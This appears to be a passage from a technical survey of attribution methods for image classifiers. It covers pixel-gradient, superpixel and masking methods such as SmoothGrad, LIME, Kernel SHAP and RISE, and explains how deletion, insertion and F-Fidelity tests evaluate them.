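A black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline. The map could therefore highlight the white bars on a woodpecker's wing but not the black ones, even if the network relies on the contrast between them. Multiplying by pixel values can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, and Smilkov and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear how much of the map's sharpness comes from the network.

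The straight path from baseline to photograph is also a choice, since other paths satisfy completeness too but give different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path as the only one that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They prove four new results, each singling out integrated gradients under a different set of conditions. Such proofs narrow the choice of method for anyone who accepts the conditions, but they don't show that the brightest pixels are the ones a user would want to find.

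### Why pixel maps look scattered

Maps of raw gradients tend to look speckled, with bright pixels next to dark ones and some far from the object. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, which would make the map accurate. Or the gradient may fluctuate so quickly between nearly identical images that its value at any single image means little. They favour the second explanation but call it a conjecture. As evidence, they gradually added noise to a photograph, too little for a person to notice, and tracked the gradients of one pixel. The gradients changed significantly, while the network kept labelling the image correctly.

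A made-up score shows how this can happen. Let a pixel with values between 0 and 1 contribute

$$f(x) = x + 0.003\sin(1000x).$$

The second term never changes the score by more than 0.003, so the pixel's contribution is practically $x$. But the gradient is $1 + 3\cos(1000x)$, which varies between −2 and 4. A change of about 0.003 in the pixel, less than one step on a scale of 256 grey levels, can move the gradient from one extreme to the other. If neighbouring pixels behave like this, their gradients will look random even though their contributions are similar.

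SmoothGrad averages the map over $J$ copies of the photograph with random noise added to each:

$$SG_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_i(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, or the value from any other pixel method. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In the example, the average over 50 copies would typically fall within about 0.3 of the true slope of 1.

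Two variants keep the noisy copies and combine them differently. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance:

$$SG^2_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} g_i(x+\eta_j)^2, \qquad VG_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\big(g_i(x+\eta_j) - SG_i\big)^2 .$$

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant that was the default in the public SmoothGrad code. Someone who ran that code may therefore not have used the published formula.

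The three quantities are related by $SG^2_i = (SG_i)^2 + VG_i$, but they can rank pixels in opposite orders. The table compares the fluctuating pixel above with a second pixel that contributes exactly $2x$, using averages over many copies.

| Method | Fluctuating pixel, contributes about $x$ | Steady pixel, contributes $2x$ |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 5.5 | 4 |
| VarGrad | 4.5 | 0 |

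SmoothGrad ranks the steady pixel first, which matches the contributions. The other two rank the fluctuating pixel first, and VarGrad gives the steady pixel a score of zero. Real networks may not behave like this example, since pixels with strong influence could also have the most variable gradients. But neither variant measures the size of a contribution directly, so how well they locate regions has to be tested.

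Even with averaging, SmoothGrad gives zero for $f(x) = \min(x,1)$ at $x = 2$ when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, because the noise almost never brings the input below 1. The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, for instance by brightening a pixel that is already white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the remaining speckle to these invalid samples.

Integrated gradients solve the saturation problem, but they look speckled too. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the speckle to the straight path. When the photograph is 10% faded in, its outlines and its finest texture are both present at 10% strength. Networks are very sensitive to fine detail, so the texture can produce erratic gradients from the start, and these are added to the total. The paper's method breaks the difference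 between baseline and photograph into simple patterns and fades them in from largest to smallest, so broad shapes usually appear before texture.

The resulting maps are cleaner and still satisfy completeness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for this order doesn't prove the maps are more faithful, and they leave that question to experiments. The same caution applies to all smoothing, because a cleaner map is worse if the network really uses scattered pixels.

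Part of the speckle comes from the display. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so if the brightness scale runs up to the largest value, nearly everything else turns black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. The cap changes the picture but hardly affects a test that ranks pixels, because it only creates ties among the top 1%.

### Dividing a photograph into superpixels

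Superpixel methods first divide the image into patches, then score each patch. A common way to make the patches is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which groups pixels by both colour and position. It describes each pixel by three colour values, $l$, $a$ and $b$, on a scale that approximates how people see colour differences, and two position coordinates, $x$ and $y$. To make $K$ patches in an image of $N$ pixels, SLIC starts with $K$ centres spaced about $w_s = \sqrt{N/K}$ pixels apart. It then assigns each pixel to the nearest centre within a limited range, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats both steps.

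"Nearest" combines a colour distance and a spatial distance, as Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, set out:

$$d_c = \sqrt{(l_j - l_i)^2 + (a_j - a_i)^2 + (b_j - b_i)^2}, \qquad d_s = \sqrt{(x_j - x_i)^2 + (y_j - y_i)^2},$$

$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2} .$$

The constant $w_c$ was 10 in the original version. A larger value reduces the influence of colour, so the patches are more compact but follow colour boundaries less closely.

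With 300 patches in a 224 × 224 photograph, $w_s$ is about 13 and patches average about 167 pixels. Suppose a red pixel on a woodpecker's crown lies 6 pixels from a centre in the background and 12 pixels from a centre on the crown. Its colour distance is 20 to the background centre and 5 to the crown centre. Its combined distance is then 2.05 to the background centre and 1.05 to the crown centre, so it joins the crown patch although that centre is twice as far away in the image.

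SLIC doesn't use the network, so its patches follow visible edges whether or not the network treats the two sides differently. If the network responds to the edge itself, as it might for the outline of a beak, the boundary between two patches could split the feature.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) scores superpixels by experiment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for any classifier, including ones that process text.

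1. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into $M$ superpixels. Any standard algorithm will do.
2. The program makes many altered copies. For each copy it first draws at random how many patches to leave visible, then which ones, and greys out the rest.
3. It runs every copy through the network and records the probability of the class in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original photograph, $\pi = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
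5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches were visible.

If $v_k$ is 1 when patch $k$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the linear model has the form

$$g(v) = \phi_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{M} \phi_k v_k ,$$

and the fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors between $g$ and the network's output. The coefficient $\phi_k$ is the score of patch $k$. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of patches, ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' image example, and fits coefficients for those alone.

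The explanation is only as good as the linear model, and the model's error on the altered copies gives some indication of how good it is. The explanation also can't represent anything that patches don't capture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole photograph, so no patch explains the label.

The copies are also random, so two runs on one photograph may give somewhat different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this randomness because distant copies count for less, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME's linear model that users shouldn't overlook.

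### Two patches that can replace each other

The results depend on which patches are visible during the measurement. For example, suppose the class score is 1 if patch A or patch B is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. This would be true of the ImageNet photograph with a computer mouse and a keyboard if either object were enough for the label.

Hiding either patch alone doesn't change the score, because the other is still visible, so by this measure neither patch matters. Showing either patch alone gives the full score of 1, so by this measure each patch accounts for the whole score. A linear model fitted to all four combinations of hidden and visible patches, weighted equally, gives each patch a coefficient of 0.5, halfway between the two measures, and has a constant of 0.25.

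| Patch A | Patch B | Score | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 | 1.25 |
| visible | hidden | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | visible | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | hidden | 0 | 0.25 |

All three answers are valid because they measure different things. Removing one patch measures whether it is necessary, showing only that patch measures whether it is sufficient, and the linear fit averages over both situations.

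LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, which changes the result again. Suppose a copy's weight is multiplied by $p$ for each hidden patch. The weighted fit then gives each patch a coefficient of $p/(1+p)$. This coefficient is 0.5 with equal weights ($p = 1$), is one third with $p = 0.5$, and approaches zero as $p$ does. The setting $\sigma$ therefore determines whether two redundant patches look moderately important or irrelevant, yet a user may never look at it. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that LIME may sample only the flat part of the network's output, where no feature seems to matter.

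Limiting the number of patches in the explanation adds to the problem. With a limit of one, LIME has to leave out either A or B, although they are equivalent. So if a photograph has many redundant patches, leaving a patch out of the explanation is weak evidence that the network ignores it.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are patches and the payoff is the score. Imagine revealing the patches one at a time and crediting each with the change it causes. In the two-patch example, if A comes first it gets 1 and B gets 0, and if B comes first the credit is reversed. The average over both orders is 0.5 each. For $M$ patches the average over all orders is

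$$\phi_k = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(M - |T| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[S(T \cup \{k\}) - S(T)\big],$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of patches that don't include $k$, and $S(T)$ is the score when only the patches in $T$ are visible.

With 50 patches there are about $10^{15}$ sets to try, so direct calculation is impossible. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's procedure gives exactly the Shapley values if it drops the limit on the number of patches and uses a particular weight for each copy with $|v|$ visible patches:

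$$\pi(v) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|v|}\,|v|\,(M-|v|)} .$$

This method, Kernel SHAP, still has to sample from the possible copies, but Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer network runs to reach a given accuracy than estimating each Shapley value separately.

With four patches, the weight is 0.25 for a copy with one visible patch, 0.125 with two and 0.25 with three. Nearly empty images therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty images little weight. The weight is infinite when all patches are visible or all are hidden, so the linear model must match the network exactly in those two cases. In the two-patch example, the constant must be 0 and the coefficients must add up to 1. The LIME fit with $p = 0.5$ doesn't meet this condition because its constant and coefficients add up to 1.11, while the score is 1.

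Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine this agreement with two other properties. An absent patch gets no credit, and a patch's credit never falls when the network changes so that the patch contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These properties hold for a given way of hiding patches, and black, grey and blurred fillings can all give different Shapley values. Ideally, $S(T)$ would be the average output over all plausible contents of the hidden patches. Nobody can compute that average for photographs, and a fixed filling only approximates it.

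The Shapley value isn't the only division that looks fair. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with integrated gradients for the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller throughout the fade-in and so determines the score. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the score stays at zero until both are present. Both divisions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. Their practical objections are that Shapley values take a lot of computation and that half-hidden images may look unlike anything the network saw in training.

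### RISE

The method in *RISE* (2018), randomized input sampling for explanation, hides random parts of the photograph without making superpixels. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it, the program switches the cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid to image size and shifts it by a random amount. The enlargement gives the mask soft edges. After thousands of such masks, the score of pixel $i$ is

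$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[F(x \circ m)\, m_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}[m_i]},$$

where $m$ is the mask, $m_i$ its value at the pixel, $F$ the network's output for the class and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over masks. Apart from the soft edges, this is the average output when the pixel is visible. Score-CAM also multiplies the photograph by soft masks, but it takes them from the network's feature maps.

If each patch in the two-patch example is visible half the time, the average score is 1 when A is visible and also 1 when B is visible. A third patch with no influence gets 0.75, because A or B is visible in three quarters of the masks. A RISE map therefore has no fixed value that means "no influence", and only the differences between its values are informative. LIME with equal weights and Kernel SHAP would both give the third patch 0.

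The random masks also add sampling noise. With 4,000 masks, the third patch's value would typically be within about 0.01 of 0.75, an error far smaller than the gap of 0.25. In a real photograph, many regions share the evidence and the gaps may be much narrower, so RISE needs a lot of masks.

According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, the soft masks produce smooth maps that agree better with human explanations. However, the smoothness comes from enlarging a coarse grid, as it does with CAM.

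### Pooling pixel scores inside patches

Hybrid methods calculate pixel scores, then combine them within each superpixel. This avoids the need for thousands of masked copies of the image, but a superpixel's score no longer measures the effect of hiding it.

XRAI, from 2019, scores pixels with integrated gradients. A single segmentation may split an important feature, so XRAI makes several overlapping segmentations and fuses the results into one map. According to Hartley and colleagues, XRAI also widens every segment by 5 pixels to include the edges around it.

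Hartley and colleagues' own method is SWAG (superpixels weighted by average gradients). It runs guided backpropagation once, takes the largest absolute value over the three colours at each pixel, as Simonyan and colleagues did, and averages within each of about 300 SLIC patches:

$$E_k = \frac{1}{|R_k|}\sum_{p \in R_k} M_p ,$$

where $R_k$ is the set of pixels in patch $k$. Averaging over some 167 pixels removes the speckle from the picture. But because SWAG takes absolute values first, positive and negative values don't cancel. A patch full of strong but erratic gradients looks as bright as one where all the pixels push the score in the same direction.

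The patches can also come from the gradients themselves. Hartley and colleagues rescale the guided gradients to run from 0 to 100 and add a third term to SLIC's distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2},$$

where $d_g$ is the difference in gradient between pixel and centre, and $w_g$ sets its influence. A second version drops the colour term, so that only gradient and position matter. (Other methods build patches from the network's activations.) Suppose 20 pixels in a patch of 100 have a guided gradient of 10 and the rest have 0. The patch scores 2. If the clustering separates the 20 pixels, they form a small patch that scores 10, and the map becomes more precise. This helps only to the extent that the guided gradients are right, since they now determine both the outline of a patch and its score.

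Hybrids share the weaknesses of the pixel method they use. Suppose a network computes the two-patch score as $\min(a + b, 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ rise from 0 to 1 as the two patches fade in. When both patches are fully visible, the output is flat, so plain gradients are zero. Guided backpropagation also gives zero if a switched-off ReLU causes the flatness, so SWAG would highlight neither patch. Integrated gradients include the gradients from where the output is still rising and give each patch 0.5, so XRAI, which builds on them, would highlight both.

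### Computing costs and access to the network

Some methods run the network several thousand times more often than others. A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients take 20 to 300 of each, and SmoothGrad repeats the method it smooths once for each noisy copy of the image. Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps for integrated gradients and 15 noisy copies, so combining the two took 375 backward passes per image. LIME typically runs the network on about 1,000 altered copies of the image, while RISE runs it on 4,000 masked copies for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

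Hartley and colleagues measured the average time per image over 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one graphics card, an Nvidia Titan X:

| Method | Network passes per image | Seconds, VGG16 | Seconds, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | one forward, one backward | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SWAG, patches from gradients only | one forward, one backward | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| SWAG, patches from the image | one forward, one backward | 0.12 | 0.18 |
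| LIME | about 1,000 forward | 5.80 | 4.76 |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 forward | 13.19 | 17.48 |
| XRAI | integrated gradients | 31.10 | 30.57 |

Newer hardware would shorten all of these times. LIME is already much faster in practice than in 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues reported around 10 minutes for one photograph. XRAI is the slowest method in the table although it needs far fewer passes than RISE, which suggests that the repeated segmentation takes up much of its time.

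Thirty seconds per image is acceptable for examining a single prediction, but a retraining test needs a map for every training and test image. At the ResNet50 speeds in the table, the 11,788 photographs of the 2011 bird dataset would take SWAG about 35 minutes, LIME 16 hours, RISE more than two days and XRAI more than four. For the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, RISE would need about eight months on that card. Hartley and colleagues left RISE and XRAI out of their retraining tests because they take so long, so the published comparisons underrepresent the slower methods.

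But the slow methods need less access to the network. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE use only its inputs and outputs, so they work even when the owner lets others submit images but keeps the weights private. They also don't need convolutional layers, so they apply without changes to vision transformers, which have no feature maps of the kind CAM was designed for. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad work on transformers too, provided the user can run a backward pass. Guided backpropagation is more restricted because its rule is specific to ReLUs, and many transformers use other functions instead. On those transformers, SWAG would need to replace guided backpropagation with another source of pixel scores, such as plain gradients.

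## Tests that hide or keep regions without retraining

The three families calculate importance so differently that comparing their formulas can't show which one finds the right region. Tests on a fixed network check this more directly and don't require annotations or a second network.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Many tests that don't retrain the network follow two procedures that *RISE* proposed in 2018. In deletion, the tester removes pixels from the photograph, starting with the ones the map ranks highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly. In insertion, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a good map should make the probability rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under its probability curve, which should be low for deletion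 and high for insertion.

Suppose a photograph of a woodpecker consists of four equal patches: head, wing, belly and background. One map ranks them in that order, and a second map swaps the head and wing. The table shows made-up probabilities after each step.

| Test and map | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, head first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
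| Deletion, wing first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Insertion, head first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, wing first | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

To get the area, the tester averages each pair of neighbouring values and then averages the results. For the first row this gives (0.85 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0) / 4 = 0.36.

The wing-first map scores better on deletion, and the head-first map scores better on insertion. The head gives the highest class score of any patch shown alone, but hiding it lowers the score only a little because the wing and belly are still visible. The wing gives a low score alone, but hiding it lowers the score more than hiding the head does. Deletion therefore tends to favor maps that rank necessary regions first, while insertion favors maps that start with sufficient ones.

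If the insertion and deletion tests use the same filling for hidden pixels, a map's insertion curve is the deletion curve of the same map with its pixel ranking reversed, read backwards.

Deletion and insertion tests often use different fillings. *RISE* uses a constant colour for deletion and a blurred version of the photograph for insertion. Restoring pixels onto a plain background creates sharp outlines that can cause wrong predictions, such as "balloon" for an oval region. Blur avoids these edges, but it works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

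Later papers ran these tests differently. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses blur for both tests and changes 224 pixels at a time. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), which tests explanations on 500 fine-grained images, also uses blur for both but changes 1.8% of the pixels at each step. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same dataset.

### Hiding or showing one region

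Kenny and colleagues tested a single highlighted region instead of computing a whole curve. They compared CAM, FAM, LIME, their own superpixel method and random maps. They fine-tuned a ResNet34 for the bird photographs of CUB-200 and used a pretrained ResNet50 for ImageNet. They took the first 500 validation images from each dataset, either hid the region or showed it alone, and recorded the logit of the class the network had predicted for the intact photograph.

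Kenny and colleagues kept the area of the regions equal within each comparison and repeated the test with coarser and finer superpixels. The comparison with LIME used regions covering about 5% of the image.

When the region was shown alone, superpixels did best, especially with more than 30 segments per image. CAM and FAM did well more consistently across the tests, and CAM was better than FAM. LIME performed about as well as Kenny and colleagues' superpixel method.

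The superpixel method had an advantage in this half of the experiment because it scores each patch the same way the test does, by showing it alone and recording the logit. Kenny and colleagues knew this could bias the results and added the hiding test partly for that reason, although they concluded from their results that it hadn't.

On ImageNet, hiding regions worked poorly for every method, probably because of the redundancy discussed earlier, but the superpixel methods, including LIME, did even worse than random maps. Kenny and colleagues suspect the outline of the hidden region is responsible. A superpixel follows visible edges, so hiding it leaves a hole shaped like the missing part, and the network may still recognise the object. The regions from CAM, FAM and the random maps have smoother shapes that cut across those edges and distort the object more. Kenny and colleagues note in support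 that all the superpixel methods had the problem, and only when regions were hidden.

If the explanation is right, the random maps were an unsuitable baseline for superpixels, because the two differed in shape as well as location. A randomly chosen superpixel would have been a fairer comparison. The outline may also have helped superpixels when they were shown alone, since a cut-out wing keeps its recognisable shape. If so, the results of both halves of the test would partly reflect the shape of the regions.

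Kenny and colleagues conclude that all the methods they tested isolate important regions and that CAM does so best overall. They rank CAM first for its consistency, although superpixels did better when regions were shown alone. A retraining experiment in the same paper also favoured CAM. Their conclusion covers only one network per dataset and doesn't extend to pixel attribution, which they didn't test.

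### Six methods on bird photographs

*Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared methods from all three families on the 2011 edition of the bird dataset, using a ResNet-101 and 600 photographs that the network had classified correctly, three for each species. The table also includes HSIC-Attribution, which builds on RISE and measures the statistical dependence between the masks and the network's output. The last column is the difference between the two scores, a combined measure proposed in *Poly-CAM*.

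| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.0647 | 0.6843 | 0.6196 |
| RISE | 0.0665 | 0.7193 | 0.6528 |
| Plain gradients | 0.0682 | 0.6585 | 0.5903 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0810 | 0.7224 | 0.6414 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.1016 | 0.6763 | 0.5747 |
| LIME | 0.1070 | 0.6812 | 0.5742 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on insertion and fourth on deletion, while plain gradients rank last on insertion and third on deletion. The deletion results alone would suggest that pixel attribution beats class activation maps on birds, but the insertion results would suggest the opposite. RISE ranks second on both tests and has the best combined score, but that score subtracts one area from the other, which weights the two tests equally for no particular reason.

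The scattered shape of gradient maps may explain much of this. Deletion with such a map leaves small holes across the photograph, which may confuse the network even if the deleted pixels carried little evidence. *RISE* gives a similar reason for using coarse masks, stating that masking pixels independently can cause large changes in confidence. Insertion with a gradient map adds isolated sharp pixels to the starting image, whereas insertion with Grad-CAM restores a whole area at once. The isolated pixels may not form a recognisable beak or wing until many are in place.

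Another result from Chen and colleagues supports this reading. Their method groups an image's pixels or patches by their rank in an existing map, then searches for a better order. Starting from HSIC-Attribution maps and using 49 groups, it scored 0.0652 on deletion and 0.6661 on insertion with square patches. With individual pixels, the scores were worse, at 0.0859 and 0.5818. The insertion scores differ by more than the whole range in the table, although both versions started from the same kind of map. But individual pixels also did worse on deletion, so scattered holes don't always do the most damage.

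RISE and HSIC-Attribution, like Score-CAM, may benefit from their similarity to the tests. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduces another method based on hiding regions and acknowledges that the method should do well on insertion because it alters the image in a comparable way. LIME and Kernel SHAP also hide regions but did poorly on deletion, so the similarity doesn't guarantee a good score. Chen and colleagues' search is closer to the tests, because it looks for regions that resemble the target class when visible and whose removal makes the remaining image less like that class. It improved both scores for every map in the table, as expected of a method that optimises nearly the same quantities.

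The ranking doesn't carry over to other images either. On both face datasets in the same paper, Grad-CAM was the worst of the six methods on deletion and on insertion. Its insertion score on one of them, Celeb-A, was 0.3721, compared with 0.5246 for LIME. Chen and colleagues report no score for a random order, so their table doesn't show how far any method is above chance.

HyperAI's online leaderboard *Image Attribution On Cub 200 2011 1* lists the same figures and adds integrated gradients, with 0.0728 for deletion and 0.0422 for insertion. The insertion value is probably an error, because plain gradients also produce scattered maps and their insertion score is more than fifteen times as high. Chen and colleagues' table doesn't include integrated gradients, so neither number can be checked against it.

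### Networks that react to the mask

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with a hidden region is unlike anything the network saw in training. A fall in probability may mean that the region mattered, or that the network is responding to the damage. The deletion scores on birds are low enough to make the second explanation plausible. If the probability started near 1 and fell in a straight line, an area under the deletion curve of 0.0665 would mean that it reached zero after only 13% of the pixels were removed, compared with 21% for LIME, the worst method on that measure.

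In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how ImageNet networks respond to hidden regions by blacking out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in 10,000 validation photographs. For one photograph of a flatworm, a ResNet-50 switched to labels such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", whether they hid the most important squares, the least important ones or a random selection. The crossword label loosely describes the pattern of black squares.

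When Jain and colleagues hid a random half of each photograph, the predictions shifted systematically towards a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once they had hidden a quarter, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. They call this missingness bias. It also appeared with other CNNs, including VGG16, and when they hid SLIC superpixels instead of squares.

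The ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least important squares first. This finding is less conclusive than the others because they ranked the squares using the network's own saliency map, which may have been wrong. The shift towards predicting crosswords and mazes when squares were hidden at random doesn't depend on a saliency map.

Missingness bias affects LIME twice, because LIME hides patches to calculate its scores and the tester then hides patches to check them. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours for the hidden squares and compared the squares it ranked highest. For the ResNet-50, the selections for different colours matched little more than random ones would. They then removed the highest-ranked squares and counted how often the ResNet-50's prediction changed. They did this with LIME's ranking for that network, its rankings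 for a ResNet-50 trained from a different random start and for a vision transformer, and a random ranking. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate.

The most cautious reading is that the test couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a random one, so LIME might still have found something real. Sampling noise could also have contributed, since Jain and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies to score the 196 squares of each photograph. But when they repeated the test with a ResNet-50 whose training included photographs with half the squares blacked out, LIME's explanation for the network did better than the other three, so noise alone can't account for the first result.

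Kenny and colleagues did find an advantage over random maps for most comparisons, which may be due to their different method. In the LIME comparison, they hid about 5% of the image and tracked one logit, whereas Jain and colleagues hid increasing amounts and counted label changes. A small mask adds less artificial content that could affect the network's output, but it also removes less evidence, which is a problem in ImageNet scenes where the evidence is redundant.

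Missingness bias may distort a comparison of the three families by lowering their scores unequally. Their masks have different shapes, and a network may react differently to scattered pixels, soft blobs and patches with crisp outlines. Even when the masks cover equal area, the test may therefore measure which shape disturbs the network most.

### Changing the filling or the output

One reply is to make the altered photograph look more natural. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and random colours for each pixel, but the results closely matched those for black. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and it left enough information that they could often roughly identify the label of a fully blurred photograph. A tester who uses blur therefore risks calling a region unimportant because the network can still use the information left in it.

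Generative models can instead fill the hidden region with realistic content, but that content may add evidence for some class, and the result then also depends on the generative model. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the unnatural images and adjusts importance scores according to how normal each masked image looks. This requires a reliable measure of normality, which is hard to obtain.

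Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave both the images and the network alone and correct the output. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class with and without masks:

$$B = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked images. If a network calls half of the intact brain scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, $B$ is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Without a shift it is zero.

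Their correction replaces the list of class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$. They choose the matrix $W$ and the list $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the network's original prediction for the intact image. On brain scans, the correction improved LIME and SHAP explanations on a measure of whether the highlighted regions are enough to keep the prediction.

The method takes little compute, but Sridhar and colleagues tested it on medical images with a vision transformer, so its value for CNNs and bird images is uncertain. The correction has 40,200 parameters for 200 species and about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are many classes and suggest a simpler version with one weight per class. The correction is also trained to restore the original prediction whatever the mask hides. If the mask hides the only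 evidence for a class, that class's score should fall, but the correction may make the fall smaller.

A third option is to use a network that can ignore missing regions, such as a vision transformer, which lets the tester leave out patches without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoided the bias. A standard CNN can't do this because its filters need a value at every position.

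### Fine-tuning on random masks

CNNs can instead learn to handle masked images, as the ResNet-50 in Jain and colleagues' second test did. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) makes this a general test by fine-tuning a copy of the network on images with random parts missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the image. Because these masks don't come from any explanation, researchers can use the same copy to test every map. But ROAR needs a new network for each method, and that network can learn class information from the shape of the method's masks.

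During the test, Zheng and colleagues hide only a random selection from the region a map highlights. If the image has $N$ pixels and the region $s$, the share they hide is

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0, \frac{\beta N}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a share they choose in advance. Take an image of 10,000 pixels with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. From a region of 1,000 pixels they would hide half, or 500. From a region of 3,000 they would hide only a third, because the limit is 1,000 pixels in total. The mask thus never removes more than the network saw missing during fine-tuning. The score is the resulting fall in accuracy. A companion score hides part of the low-ranked region instead, and there a small fall is better.

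To check the test, Zheng and colleagues replaced more and more of a Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad-Squared map with noise, assuming that each noisier version was worse. They then checked how well various tests recovered the order from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlations for hiding the highlighted region in a ResNet, where −1 means that a test ranked the versions perfectly and +1 that it reversed the order.

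| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the whole region | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Hiding a random part, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, the ordinary hiding test gave noisier maps better scores. A likely reason is that noise breaks a compact region into scattered pixels, and hiding scattered pixels disturbs the network more. The same effect could have helped plain gradients beat Grad-CAM on deletion in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

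F-Fidelity is the best of the four, but fine-tuning made a clear difference only in that one case. In the other three, hiding a random part of the region was enough for a perfect score. A tester who can't fine-tune a network could therefore get much of the benefit by hiding only a random part of the region.

When Zheng and colleagues kept the highlighted region and hid the rest, all four tests gave the correct order on both datasets. This doesn't establish that insertion is more trustworthy than deletion, because noise makes a map both less accurate and more scattered, and either change makes the kept region harder to recognise. The keeping tests could have reached the right order by penalising scatter alone, in which case they might give too low a score to a pixel map that is scattered because the network does use scattered pixels.

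F-Fidelity also addresses how large a region to test. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the score rises as the tester enlarges the region until the region contains all the most influential pixels, and falls once the region is large enough for the limit on hidden pixels to apply. The tester can then use the peak to find the size of the important region. The proof assumes that the map ranks the pixels correctly and that the pixels fall into distinct groups, with equal influence within each group.

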